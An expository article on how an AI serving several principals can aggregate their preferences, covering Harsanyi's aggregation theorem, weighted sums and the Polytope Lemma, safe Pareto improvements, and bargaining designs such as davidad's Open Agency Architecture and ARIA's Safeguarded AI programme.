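# Pareto and unanimity constraints for AI systems serving several principals

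## One agent, several principals, and the weighted-sum answer

Pareto and unanimity constraints are rules for an AI system that acts on behalf of several parties who want different things. A Pareto constraint allows only actions that make at least one party better off and none worse off than a stated baseline, such as the status quo. A unanimity constraint allows only actions that every party accepts, so each party holds a veto. Both are alternatives to an older and simpler method from welfare economics, which gives each party a weight and has the system maximize the weighted sum of their utilities.

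*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) illustrates the problem with two cases. In the first, a couple buys a domestic robot and gives it conflicting commands. If they cannot agree on how it should behave, they can buy two robots, which may then work against each other. In the second, two nations, allies or adversaries, must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI system together or build one each, and they may end up in an arms race if they cannot agree. A follow-up paper, *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), adds cases between these two in scale, such as office software that a whole team controls or a security system that several companies share.

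A principal is a person, firm, state or other party on whose behalf the AI acts. A policy is a rule for what the AI does after every possible history of observations and actions. Choosing a policy for the household robot therefore means deciding in advance what it will do if one owner falls ill, or if both call for it at once. A principal's prior is the set of probabilities the principal assigns before the AI has observed anything.

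Utility can be defined from a person's preferences between gambles, so it need not be a quantity of pleasure. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an example with fruit. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, and assign them utilities of 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, a strawberry has utility 0.7 for her. The expected utility of any gamble is the utility of each outcome times its probability, added up. A person whose preferences obey a few axioms (she can rank any two gambles, her rankings contain no cycles, and they meet two more technical conditions) always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

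### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the result behind the weighted sum in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states this aggregation theorem with three conditions. Each individual's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. The group's ranking obeys them too. And the group's ranking respects a Pareto condition: if everyone finds gamble A at least as good as gamble B, so does the group, and if in addition someone finds A strictly better, the group ranks A strictly higher. It follows that there are fixed numbers w₁, w₂ and so on such that the group ranks gambles by the expected value of

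w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where U₁ to Uₙ are the individuals' utilities. Harsanyi's original version asked only that the group be indifferent whenever everyone is, which leaves room for zero or negative weights. The stronger Pareto condition rules those out.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone works with the same probabilities, a premise that is easy to overlook because it is built into the set-up. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain it by comparing roulette, where everyone uses the same probabilities, with a horse race, where each bettor has their own. The theorem does not carry over to the horse race.

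Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the proof fits the household robot well enough. The robot is shopping for Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. On the group's scale, a banana for each has a value of 1 and a coconut for each has a value of 0. The next step is to find x, the group value of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob.

A robot can use either of two fair coin tosses to decide which fruit Ann and Bob get. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives each a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither has any reason to care which toss the robot uses, so by the Pareto condition the group is also indifferent.

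The first toss is worth half of x to the group. The second is worth half the value of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half the value of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". If an apple has utility a for Ann, she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that yields a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob gets a coconut either way, so the group must be indifferent too. If w is the group value of "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob", then "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" is worth a × w. By the same reasoning, if a strawberry has utility s for Bob and v is the group value of "coconut for Ann, banana for Bob", then "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob" is worth s × v. The two tosses are worth the same to the group, so x = aw + sv, a weighted sum. The addition comes from calculating expected values, and the Pareto condition links the group's values to Ann's and Bob's utilities.

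Everyone has to agree on the coin's odds. If Bob thought heads was more likely than tails, he would prefer the first toss, which gives him the strawberry on heads, and the argument would fail.

Critch and Russell give a geometric version for policies. Each policy is a point on a graph, with one principal's expected utility on each axis. Because the AI can choose randomly between any two policies at the start, every point on the line segment between them is also available, so the set of points is convex. At any point on its upper-right edge, where one principal can gain only at the other's expense, a straight line can touch the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the two priority weights (the numbers by which the AI multiplies each principal's expected utility). When the principals share their beliefs, the same weights remain correct at every later decision, and Critch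 and Russell recover Harsanyi's formula as a corollary. When their priors differ, keeping the weights fixed as observations come in can leave both principals worse off than necessary.

Even when beliefs agree, one can question whether a group should obey expected utility theory just because its members do. Suppose the robot has a single concert ticket to hand out, Ann and Bob want it equally, and their weights are equal. The weighted total is the same whether the robot gives the ticket to Ann or tosses a coin for it. Many people think the toss is fairer, and anyone who wants the group's ranking to reflect that has to give up one of the theory's axioms for the group. The economist Peter Diamond extended egalitarian objections to risky choices in 1967, and Mongin and Pivato treat the resulting debate as one of the two main disputes that the theorem started.

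### Where the weights come from

The theorem shows that weights exist. As Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, remark, Harsanyi "does not identify the weights".

The gap is wider than it looks, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. Ann's scale ran from 0 to 1, but a scale from 0 to 100 could describe the same preferences, and in an unweighted sum her preferences would count a hundred times as much. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody decides how large a step on Ann's scale matches a given step on Bob's. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility.

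Harsanyi thought the problem of comparing utility between people was real but overrated. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) starts with the question of which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, a kind of comparison people make all the time. It separates comparisons of levels (is Ann better off than Bob?) from comparisons of differences (would Ann gain more from the ticket than Bob?). A weighted sum needs only comparisons of differences. Harsanyi says we make these comparisons by estimating how a person's upbringing, education and constitution shape what they get out of a situation. He thought these estimates were meaningful, though they may be badly wrong, especially across cultures. The economist Lionel Robbins had argued in 1932 that they were meaningless. Harsanyi's position seems reasonable for two people sharing a robot, but it helps much less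 with two states, since a state has no upbringing or constitution, in that sense, to base an estimate on.

Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining an observer who has the same chance of turning out to be any member of the group, with that member's tastes. If the observer obeys expected utility theory, they rank outcomes by the average of everyone's utilities. The philosopher John Rawls objected to treating ignorance of who one is as a lottery with equal odds. Mongin and Pivato add that if observers may assign unequal odds, each can reach a different answer, and there is no argument for picking one. Taking the average also requires putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, which was the original difficulty.

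A more mechanical fix is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst outcome counts 0 and their best counts 1, and then add. The result then depends on which outcomes set the ends of the scale. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If the scales cover only these two options, x counts 1 and y counts 0 for each of the four healthy children, the reverse holds for the sick child, and x wins by four to one. If the scales also cover conceivable outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to a healthy child's rescaled utility, and y wins easily. Peitler and Schlag derive both ways of scaling from plausible-looking axioms. An AI that rescaled its principals' utilities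 over only the available options would choose x in a case like this one.

In the most recent attempt to find a common yardstick, *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) treat utilities as comparable when each unit of some good, real or notional, raises everyone's utility by the same amount, much as a dollar might. Often several such yardsticks are available, and they generally lead to different rankings for the group. Caradonna and Raines show that, for people who obey expected utility theory, three familiar methods (Harsanyi's sum, the 0-to-1 sum, and John Nash's rule, which multiplies gains instead of adding them) differ only in the yardstick. Their result makes the problem clearer than Harsanyi's work did, but choosing a yardstick still takes some further economic or moral judgment.

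A separate dispute is about what is being summed. Expected utilities depend on how a person feels about gambles, and a cautious person's utility may rise more and more slowly as their life improves. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with 0 have a total of about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. The economist Amartya Sen objected on these grounds that Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome has the most total well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one. The designer of a shared AI can avoid this dispute to some extent, because the theorem constrains how the system ranks policies whatever the numbers are called.

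### Why some designers want constraints instead

Suppose the weights are settled. The sum may still come out highest when one principal loses.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study an AI agent that maximizes the summed utility of several principals who differ in patience. In their leading example, two people own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, at a cost of $1 million each, and earn $6 million each in every later year. The patient owner values money a year away at two thirds of money now, and the impatient owner values it at one third. The sum is highest if the agent waits two years and then expands. By their formula, the patient owner's total is then about 9.9 (in millions of today's dollars), compared with 9 if the hotel never expands, while the impatient owner's total falls from 4.5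 to about 4.2. The agent makes one owner poorer, by that owner's own valuation, because the other gains more. The impatient owner loses from expansion at any date, so a rule against making either owner worse off than under business as usual would forbid it unless the patient owner could pay compensation.

Whether this counts as a fault depends on one's ethics. A utilitarian would say the agent did its job, and that a rule letting one owner block a larger gain for the other protects whoever prefers the status quo. Someone who thinks an agent owes something to each principal separately will side with the impatient owner.

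The other motive is practical, and it applies even to people who don't object to sacrificing one party for a higher total. Principals usually have to agree before they can have a shared system. Critch argues that unless joint ownership is attractive enough to each party, the parties will build their own systems, and the question of whose values a joint system ought to serve will be moot. Difficult bargaining can also lead them to build separately. In Critch and Russell's example, if the two nations cannot settle on a policy, each may hurry to build its own military AI. They write that "everyone loses" under such conditions, in which each nation has less time to make sure that its system is safe and does what its builders want.

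Strategists describe the choice in similar terms. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race between the United States and China to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating but each prefers to race if it expects the other to race. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries jointly back a single laboratory, which is close to a real-world version of Critch's second case. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, takes a less ambitious position and values each country's progress on AI safety, with some contact between them, more than an agreement to do the same things.

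How much a party can demand for joining depends on how well it expects to do alone. A state that thinks it would win the race safely has little reason to accept equal weights, or any weights that leave it with less than it expects from winning. If the parties share beliefs, every policy on the upper-right edge of the set still maximizes some fixed weighted sum, even when each party has a veto. Requiring that each party do at least as well as it would alone only narrows the range of acceptable weights. Critch's theory does not include this requirement, and it makes no allowance for parties whose alternatives to a deal differ. *New paper*, the announcement of Critch's result by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists this limitation first among topics for future work.

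## Pareto-improving, Pareto-optimal and jointly acceptable policies

A policy is Pareto-improving if each principal does at least as well under it as it would alone, Pareto-optimal if no principal could do better without another doing worse, and jointly acceptable if every principal agrees to it. All three conditions go by the names of Pareto or unanimity and are easy to confuse, but a policy can meet one of them and fail the other two.

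### Three requirements

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy gives one principal higher expected utility without giving another lower expected utility. Critch and Russell calculate each principal's expected utility using that principal's own beliefs. Weak Pareto optimality, a looser condition, requires only that no available policy give every principal strictly higher expected utility. Neither condition involves comparing the policy with a baseline.

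A policy is Pareto-improving if it gives every principal at least as much expected utility as a stated baseline and gives at least one of them more. The same policy may not be Pareto-improving relative to a different baseline.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which an option can meet one of these conditions but not another. An agent has five options, each scored on two objectives, which can stand for Ann and Bob. Only the option that scores (0.8, 0.7) is Pareto-optimal. The option that scores (0.8, 0.2) is weakly optimal because no option gives Ann more than 0.8, but it isn't Pareto-optimal because Bob could get 0.7 without Ann getting less. If the baseline is the option that scores (0.1, 0.1), then (0.3, 0.5) is an improvement for both of them, though it is still well below (0.8, 0.7).

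A policy satisfies a unanimity constraint if every principal accepts it. The principals' utilities alone do not determine whether they accept it. A principal may reject a beneficial policy while holding out for a better one, or accept a harmful policy by mistake, out of generosity, or because refusing is difficult. Improvement and acceptance coincide only if each principal accepts exactly the policies that leave them better off than refusing would, and if improvement is measured against the outcome of refusal.

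The word "unanimous" has another meaning in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) call a method unanimous if it selects what everyone likes best whenever their preferences are identical. They show that random dictatorship, which draws one participant by lot and follows that person's wishes, is unanimous in this sense. But it gives nobody a veto, and participants who aren't drawn may end up worse off than before.

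### An example with three principals

Suppose a bank, a retailer and an airline share a security system and have agreed on comparable utility scales. The system can follow policy A, B or C, or choose one of these policies by lottery at the start. The table shows what each company expects to gain from each policy, relative to a baseline of zero.

| Policy | Bank | Retailer | Airline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
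| A | 10 | 10 | −3 | 17 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Lottery: 20% A, 80% B | 5.2 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 10.6 |

With equal weights, the AI chooses A, which has the highest total. An improvement constraint rules out A because the airline loses 3. It leaves B and C, which benefit all three companies. A is still Pareto-optimal, because every alternative is worse for the bank and the retailer, so requiring only Pareto optimality would not protect the airline.

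One policy dominates another if it is at least as good for every principal and better for at least one. Neither A nor B dominates C, because the airline prefers C to A and the bank prefers C to B. C is therefore Pareto-optimal if the AI must pick one of the three policies. But the lottery between A and B dominates C. It gives the bank 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, and the same calculation gives the retailer 4.4 and the airline 1.0. The bank and the retailer do better than under C, and the airline does equally well. If A's probability is slightly lower, say 18%, all three companies do strictly better than under C, so C is not even weakly optimal when the AI can use lotteries.

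The airline may still object. Under C it gains 1 for certain, whereas the lottery gives it an 80% chance of gaining 2 and a 20% chance of losing 3. Ex ante, judged by expectations before the draw, the lottery is as good for the airline as C. Dislike of risk cannot explain the objection, because a utility scale built from preferences between gambles, like Ann's scale for fruit, already takes that dislike into account. But if A comes up, the airline is worse off ex post, judged by the result, than under the baseline. It would then rather leave, and it will do so if it still has a veto.

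An improvement constraint that applies ex post allows only B, C and lotteries between them. Within that smaller set, C is Pareto-optimal again, because no other option gives the bank as much as 5. A designer therefore has to decide whether the constraint applies ex ante or ex post before checking whether a policy is Pareto-optimal.

The companies may not all accept a policy even if it is a Pareto improvement. The bank prefers the lottery to B and the airline prefers B to the lottery, though both options improve on the baseline in expectation. If each company has a veto and holds out for its favourite, they may all end up with zero. Choosing among several improvements requires a bargaining solution, because the improvement constraint does not determine which one to pick.

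### The Polytope Lemma

An AI that maximizes a weighted total would never choose C, provided that no weight is negative and at least one is positive. The 18% lottery gives every company strictly more than C, so its weighted total is higher than C's. The lottery's total is an average of the totals for A and B, so at least one of those must also be higher than C's.

Critch and Russell call the general result the Polytope Lemma. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the principals' expected utilities, each by that principal's own beliefs. If the AI can draw lots between policies at the start, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes

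w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₙEₙ

for some weights, none of them negative and not all of them zero. The proof is short.

Each policy can be represented as a list of n expected utilities, one for each principal, and S is the set of all lists that the AI can achieve. As in the graph for two principals, S is convex because the AI can draw lots between any two policies. This holds even if the principals disagree about everything else, as long as they agree on the odds of the draw.

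Let v be the list for a Pareto-optimal policy, and let T be the set of all lists, achievable or not, that give every principal strictly more than v. T is convex too. S and T have no list in common, because an achievable list in T would make every principal better off than v, contradicting Pareto optimality.

By a standard theorem of geometry, a flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can separate two convex sets that have no point in common. For S and T, this means there are weights, not all zero, that give every list in T a weighted sum at least as high as that of every list in S. None of these weights can be negative. If w₁ were negative, raising the first principal's utility far enough would give a list still in T whose weighted sum is below that of v, which is in S.

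T contains lists arbitrarily close to v. If some list in S had a higher weighted sum than v, it would also have a higher sum than some of those nearby lists, and the separation rules that out. So v has the highest weighted sum in S, which completes the proof. The argument needs only the draw and Pareto optimality. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, it does not assume that the group's ranking obeys expected utility theory or that the principals have the same beliefs.

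Critch and Russell also state the converse, that any policy which maximizes such a sum is Pareto-optimal. This can fail when a weight is zero. If Ann has a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 0 in the five-option example, the options that score (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2) tie, and the AI may pick the second, which gives Bob 0.5 less and Ann no more. With a zero weight, a maximizing policy is guaranteed to be only weakly Pareto-optimal. If every weight is strictly positive, it is guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal, because a policy that gave one principal more and nobody less would raise the sum.

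That guarantee depends on knowing the utilities. If the AI learns them from people's choices, its estimates will contain errors, and a weighted sum of the estimates amounts to a sum of the true objectives with somewhat different weights. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives conditions under which those weights stay strictly positive, which keeps the chosen policy Pareto-optimal.

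A designer usually loses nothing by requiring strictly positive weights. Qiu and colleagues prove that for an agent with finitely many states, actions and steps, the achievable set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. If the agent may also randomize, strictly positive weights yield all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others. Critch and Russell's achievable set is also a polytope, so their lemma holds in both directions once it requires strictly positive weights.

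When the set of achievable utilities is curved, a Pareto-optimal policy may not maximize any weighted sum with positive weights. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two people and two goods, say tea and coffee. Ann's utility is her share of the tea. Bob's is the square root of his share of the tea plus his share of the coffee. Giving Ann all the tea and Bob all the coffee is Pareto-optimal. But moving one ten-thousandth of the tea from Ann to Bob lowers her utility by 0.0001 and raises his by 0.01, a hundred times as much. This transfer raises the weighted sum if Bob's weight is more than a hundredth of Ann's, and for any other positive weight, a small enough transfer does. Ann keeps all the tea only if Bob's weight is zero, and then the AI has no reason to give Bob the coffee.

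*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) discusses the same gap and notes that specialists say such optima are not "proper". Che and colleagues close the gap by maximizing in rounds. The AI first maximizes Ann's utility alone, then chooses among the tied outcomes by maximizing a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities. They prove that an outcome is Pareto-optimal exactly when it survives some series of such rounds in which the last round gives everyone a strictly positive weight.

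### What a constraint does to the weights

A designer who requires Pareto optimality therefore still has to choose weights. If that is the only requirement, the designer could give the airline a millionth of the weight of the others and still satisfy it. An improvement constraint would restrict which weights the designer can choose.

If the bank's and the retailer's weights stay at 1 and the airline's weight is k, the weighted total is 20 − 3k for A and 7 + 2k for B. Any k below 2.6 is inadmissible because the AI would choose A, which the constraint forbids. Above 2.6, the AI chooses B. At exactly 2.6, A and B tie with each other and with every lottery between them.

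The designer can also reach the same number, 2.6, by keeping equal weights and adding the condition that no company may expect a loss. The best the AI can then do is a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B, which gives expected gains of (6.4, 5.8, 0) and a total of 12.2. Letting the airline lose one unit would raise the total by 1.6. This 1.6 is called a Lagrange multiplier, and adding it to the airline's original weight of 1 gives 2.6. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this idea to train language models under constraints, by finding the best multipliers and then solving an unconstrained problem.

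Weights alone do not always settle the AI's choice, however. An AI with weights of 1, 1 and 2.6 is indifferent between the permitted lottery and A, so it still needs the constraint to break the tie. Qiu and colleagues regard such ties as a general weakness of weighted sums, since one set of weights fits many policies on a flat part of the boundary. They prefer Tchebycheff scalarization, which multiplies each principal's shortfall from their best possible result by a weight and makes the largest product as small as possible. This rule can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, even if the AI cannot draw lots. With weights of 1, 0.1 and 2 for the bank, the retailer and the airline, for instance, it selects C, because the largest weighted shortfall is 5 under C, compared with 10 under A and 6 under B. The designer still has to choose the weights.

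Wojtowicz and colleagues apply constraints of this kind to AI models that make many choices between two options, affecting a whole population. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome, with weights that differ between people, and measure utility relative to a model that chooses at random. Under these assumptions, the achievable effects form a convex polytope, and maximizing total welfare subject to a floor for each person or group becomes a routine optimization problem. They try the method on people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

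A floor of zero in their model means only that nobody does worse than under coin tosses. For every achievable result, making the opposite choice each time would turn every gain into an equal loss, so the random model is exactly in the middle of what is possible. Few institutions allocate kidneys by coin toss, so whether the floor protects anyone in practice depends on how people would fare without the AI.

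### Safe Pareto improvements

So far, a single AI has acted for all the principals. The term "safe Pareto improvement" belongs to a different setting, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced. In that setting, each principal has a separate delegate, and the delegates play a game against one another. The principals do not know how the delegates will play, and they agree to change the game rather than choose an outcome. The change leaves each principal at least as well off as in the original game, however the delegates play.

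In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that turns out to contain oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or hold back, and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both commissions will arm. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and each country gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1.

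The two parliaments can improve on this by telling their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. To the commissions, the new game has the same payoffs as the old one, so they should play it the same way. But an unarmed clash is really worth 1 to each country, so a harmless dispute replaces any war that would have happened, and every other result is worth what it was before. Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, or one side could arm and invade.

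If the commissions would have played the game's symmetric equilibrium, each demanding the desert one time in four, the chance of war was one in sixteen, and the change raises each country's expected utility from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments need not know or agree on the chance of war, since neither country loses from the change whatever that chance was. This guarantee is stronger than the airline's, because the lottery between A and B matched C for the airline only on average, while the parliaments' change leaves neither country worse off in any case that could have arisen. A country can still lose the desert. If Aliceland's commission would have held back while Bobbesia's made a demand, Aliceland still gets 0.

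The guarantee assumes that delegates never choose an option when another is better for them whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) bases its formal definition on the second assumption. The definition matches each outcome of the old game with outcomes of the new one. No match may make anyone worse off, and at least one possible outcome must get strictly better for someone. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to outsiders who decide which game other people will play.

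This indirect method is useful because principals may disagree about what would happen without a deal. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the problem with Chicken, a game in which each player wants to dare while the other swerves. If each player expects the other to swerve, neither regards a coin toss to decide who swerves as an improvement, even though it looks fair. Even a player who privately expects to swerve has a reason to say otherwise. An ordinary improvement constraint is hard to apply here because the players cannot agree on the baseline.

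A safe improvement need not be Pareto-optimal. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's variants of Chicken, a crash gives each player a payoff of −9, and the players agree to play a new game with the same structure in which a crash gives each −2. Every outcome of the new game is better for at least one player than the outcome it replaces and worse for neither, but a crash is still far worse for both players than if both swerve, which gives each 4.

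The principals may not accept a safe Pareto improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, points out that a party may bargain more aggressively once conflict is less harmful, and that others who foresee this may refuse to take part. The parties may also insist on different improvements. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine two parties who could replace a war over territory with a lottery. One will accept only a lottery that matches its chances of winning the war, and the other will accept only even odds.

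Macé and colleagues take a partial answer from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Suppose AI agents can verify each other's code and commit to their strategies at the same time, and none expects that adopting the scheme will make the others bargain harder. Then each agent has its own reason to adopt a strategy that, if all do so, guarantees it at least as much as its least favourite efficient deal. This rules out the worst conflicts, but the parties may still fail to reach an efficient deal. The assumptions are also demanding, because states and companies rarely show each other their decision procedures or commit at the same moment.

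Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, because every payment that improves a deal for one player comes out of the other's share.

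## Designs for advanced AI that bargain on behalf of stakeholders

Some designs for advanced AI leave the choice among possible deals to a bargaining procedure inside the system. The software engineer David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, described one in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). He wanted an AI that could end the period of acute risk from AI without creating worse dangers. He called the post an early draft, and in March 2024 he added that his later work had largely superseded it. The later work keeps the bargaining step but describes it in only a sentence or two, so the draft is still useful for understanding how the step would work.

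### The Open Agency Architecture

First, an AI system helps the stakeholders' representatives set an agenda of which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. Other AI services build a formal model of the world from scientific data, in a form that people can read and check. Where the science is uncertain, the model uses a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A version-control system, like the ones programmers use to track changes to code, records who has reviewed each part, where stakeholders defer to one another and where they agree to disagree.

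Services called elicitors then help each stakeholder express their wishes in the language of the model. Some elicitors look for futures that satisfy the wishes as written but that people would probably hate. For example, a government that asked only for cheap electricity might see a future in which electricity is cheap because the factories have closed, and revise its request.

Next, the system uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) inside a simulation to search for policies that do well under various weightings of the stakeholders' wishes, while a simulator supplies ways each policy could go wrong. Varying the weights is sensible because, by Critch and Russell's lemma, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum.

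A "bargaining solver" calculates how much utility each stakeholder would get from each policy and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution. If the solution involves a lottery, the solver uses a source of random numbers that anyone can verify. Dalrymple does not say in this post which bargaining solution he has in mind or what the stakeholders get if there is no deal.

Finally, the stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on the status-quo trajectory (the course the world is already on), and decide whether to deploy the policy. Dalrymple suggests deciding by a weighted majority vote, "or something that a weighted majority prefers to majority vote".

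The design therefore does not require unanimity. Suppose the bank, the retailer and the airline that share a security system have one vote each. A solver that did not measure gains from the status quo could propose policy A, which harms only the airline, and A would pass by two votes to one. The voters see the status quo for comparison, but the design does not guarantee each stakeholder at least that outcome. A stakeholder with more than half of the voting weight could block any policy alone, while smaller ones would need allies. Dalrymple does not say how to set the voting weights.

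He does require a gain for everyone earlier, when parties decide whether to adopt the approach. He hypothesizes that the necessary verification methods will be available soon enough to make the switch a strong Pareto improvement for a coalition large enough to carry it out. This would not guarantee a gain for people outside the coalition.

### Fair Pareto improvements

Dalrymple set a higher standard in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). The last problem on the list concerns "pivotal processes", courses of action that would end the period of acute risk. He writes that anyone who proposes such a process has an ethical obligation to bring it "as close as possible" to a fair Pareto improvement for every citizen, judged by the citizens themselves and also from an impersonal view of well-being. He adds the practical reason that engineers, governments and other stakeholders need to be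 able to work together without hiding their goals.

The words "as close as possible" make this an aim rather than a strict constraint. A plan that harms a few people could still qualify if nobody can find a better one. The two measures can also conflict, because people sometimes want things that are bad for them. Dalrymple does not say which should take priority.

He proposes accepting different models and goals from all stakeholders and looking for a Nash bargaining solution "with respect to the random dictator policy". Taken literally, the random dictator policy is a poor baseline for any stakeholder the others would sacrifice. If the three companies drew lots to decide who picks the policy, the bank and the retailer would each choose A, and the airline would choose B. On average, the airline would lose about 1.3. A policy could then count as an improvement for the airline even if it left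 the airline worse off than having no shared system.

Replying to a critic, Dalrymple explained that the dictator may choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. On this reading, the bank and the retailer would choose the lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B, which leaves the airline with no expected loss. The airline would still choose B. Before the draw, the expected gains are 5.6 for the bank, about 4.9 for the retailer and about 0.7 for the airline. Nash's rule would change nothing here, because no policy or lottery would give one company more without giving another less. In other cases, everyone may be able to gain more than the draw gives them, and the Nash bargain would determine how they share the extra gain.

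Citizens have no vote in this proposal. Their protection depends on the AI's calculation of their interests, so an error could remove it, and they cannot refuse a change that the AI calculates will benefit them. If some citizens count other people's gains as losses, the AI may also find no Pareto improvement to choose.

### ARIA's work on bargaining and consent

Dalrymple took these ideas to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, where he directed a £59 million programme. In its thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI that makes sure another AI operates only within agreed limits. One of his examples caps the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing, which comes close to an improvement constraint for each person. But the cap covers only specified harms, and it permits a small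 chance of them.

One branch of the programme was to help stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risks, suggest bargaining solutions and make the final decisions about deployment. Dalrymple does not say whether one stakeholder's refusal would stop a deployment.

In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of work in this area. ARIA wanted "quantitative bargaining solutions" for cases in which stakeholders' goals and attitudes to risk are irreconcilable. Researchers might, for example, combine several parties' lists of states to reach and states to avoid into one score for possible futures. They might also use reinforcement learning to explore the Pareto-optimal policies and find, in a reasonable number of steps, the one that matches a bargaining solution.

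ARIA later funded six teams. The project closest to the bargaining question is Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems, led by Markus Brill, a specialist in social choice theory. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from this project, examines which options a society should permit and leaves the choice among them to a later stage. Each person reports a utility for every option and says which options they consent to. The permitted set can range from no options to all of them. This approach is better suited to setting safety limits than to the job of Dalrymple's solver, which must choose a single policy.

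Dong and colleagues give minorities veto power in proportion to their size rather than requiring unanimity. In their basic rule, which adapts work by the economist Hervé Moulin, a coalition that makes up a share q of the population can block an option if all its members reject it and they all prefer more than 1 − q of the options to it. With 100 people and 20 options, a coalition of 30 can block an option that all its members reject if they agree that at least 15 others are better. One person alone cannot block any option, because they would have to prefer all 20 options to it, and there are only 19 others.

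Under the basic rule, an option that hardly anyone accepts may pass if its opponents disagree about what would be better. A second version, the approval-weighted veto core, addresses this by comparing a coalition's size with the number of people who accept the option instead of with the whole population. Among 100 people, a coalition of 10 can rule out about 11% of the options whatever the others say, and a coalition of 30 can rule out about 43%. An option can pass only if at least half the population accepts it.

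In the three-company example, suppose each company accepts any policy that leaves it no worse off than the baseline, so that only the airline rejects A. Under the basic rule, the airline cannot block A. It is a third of the group, so it would have to prefer more than two thirds of the options to A, and B and C are exactly two thirds. The approval-weighted rule compares the airline with the two companies that accept A, so the airline needs to prefer only more than half of the options to A. B and C are enough to meet that threshold, so it can block A.

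If the menu also includes every lottery between the three policies, the airline prefers almost every option to A, so it can block A under either rule. A minority's veto therefore depends on what else is on the menu, which gives some power to whoever chooses the options.

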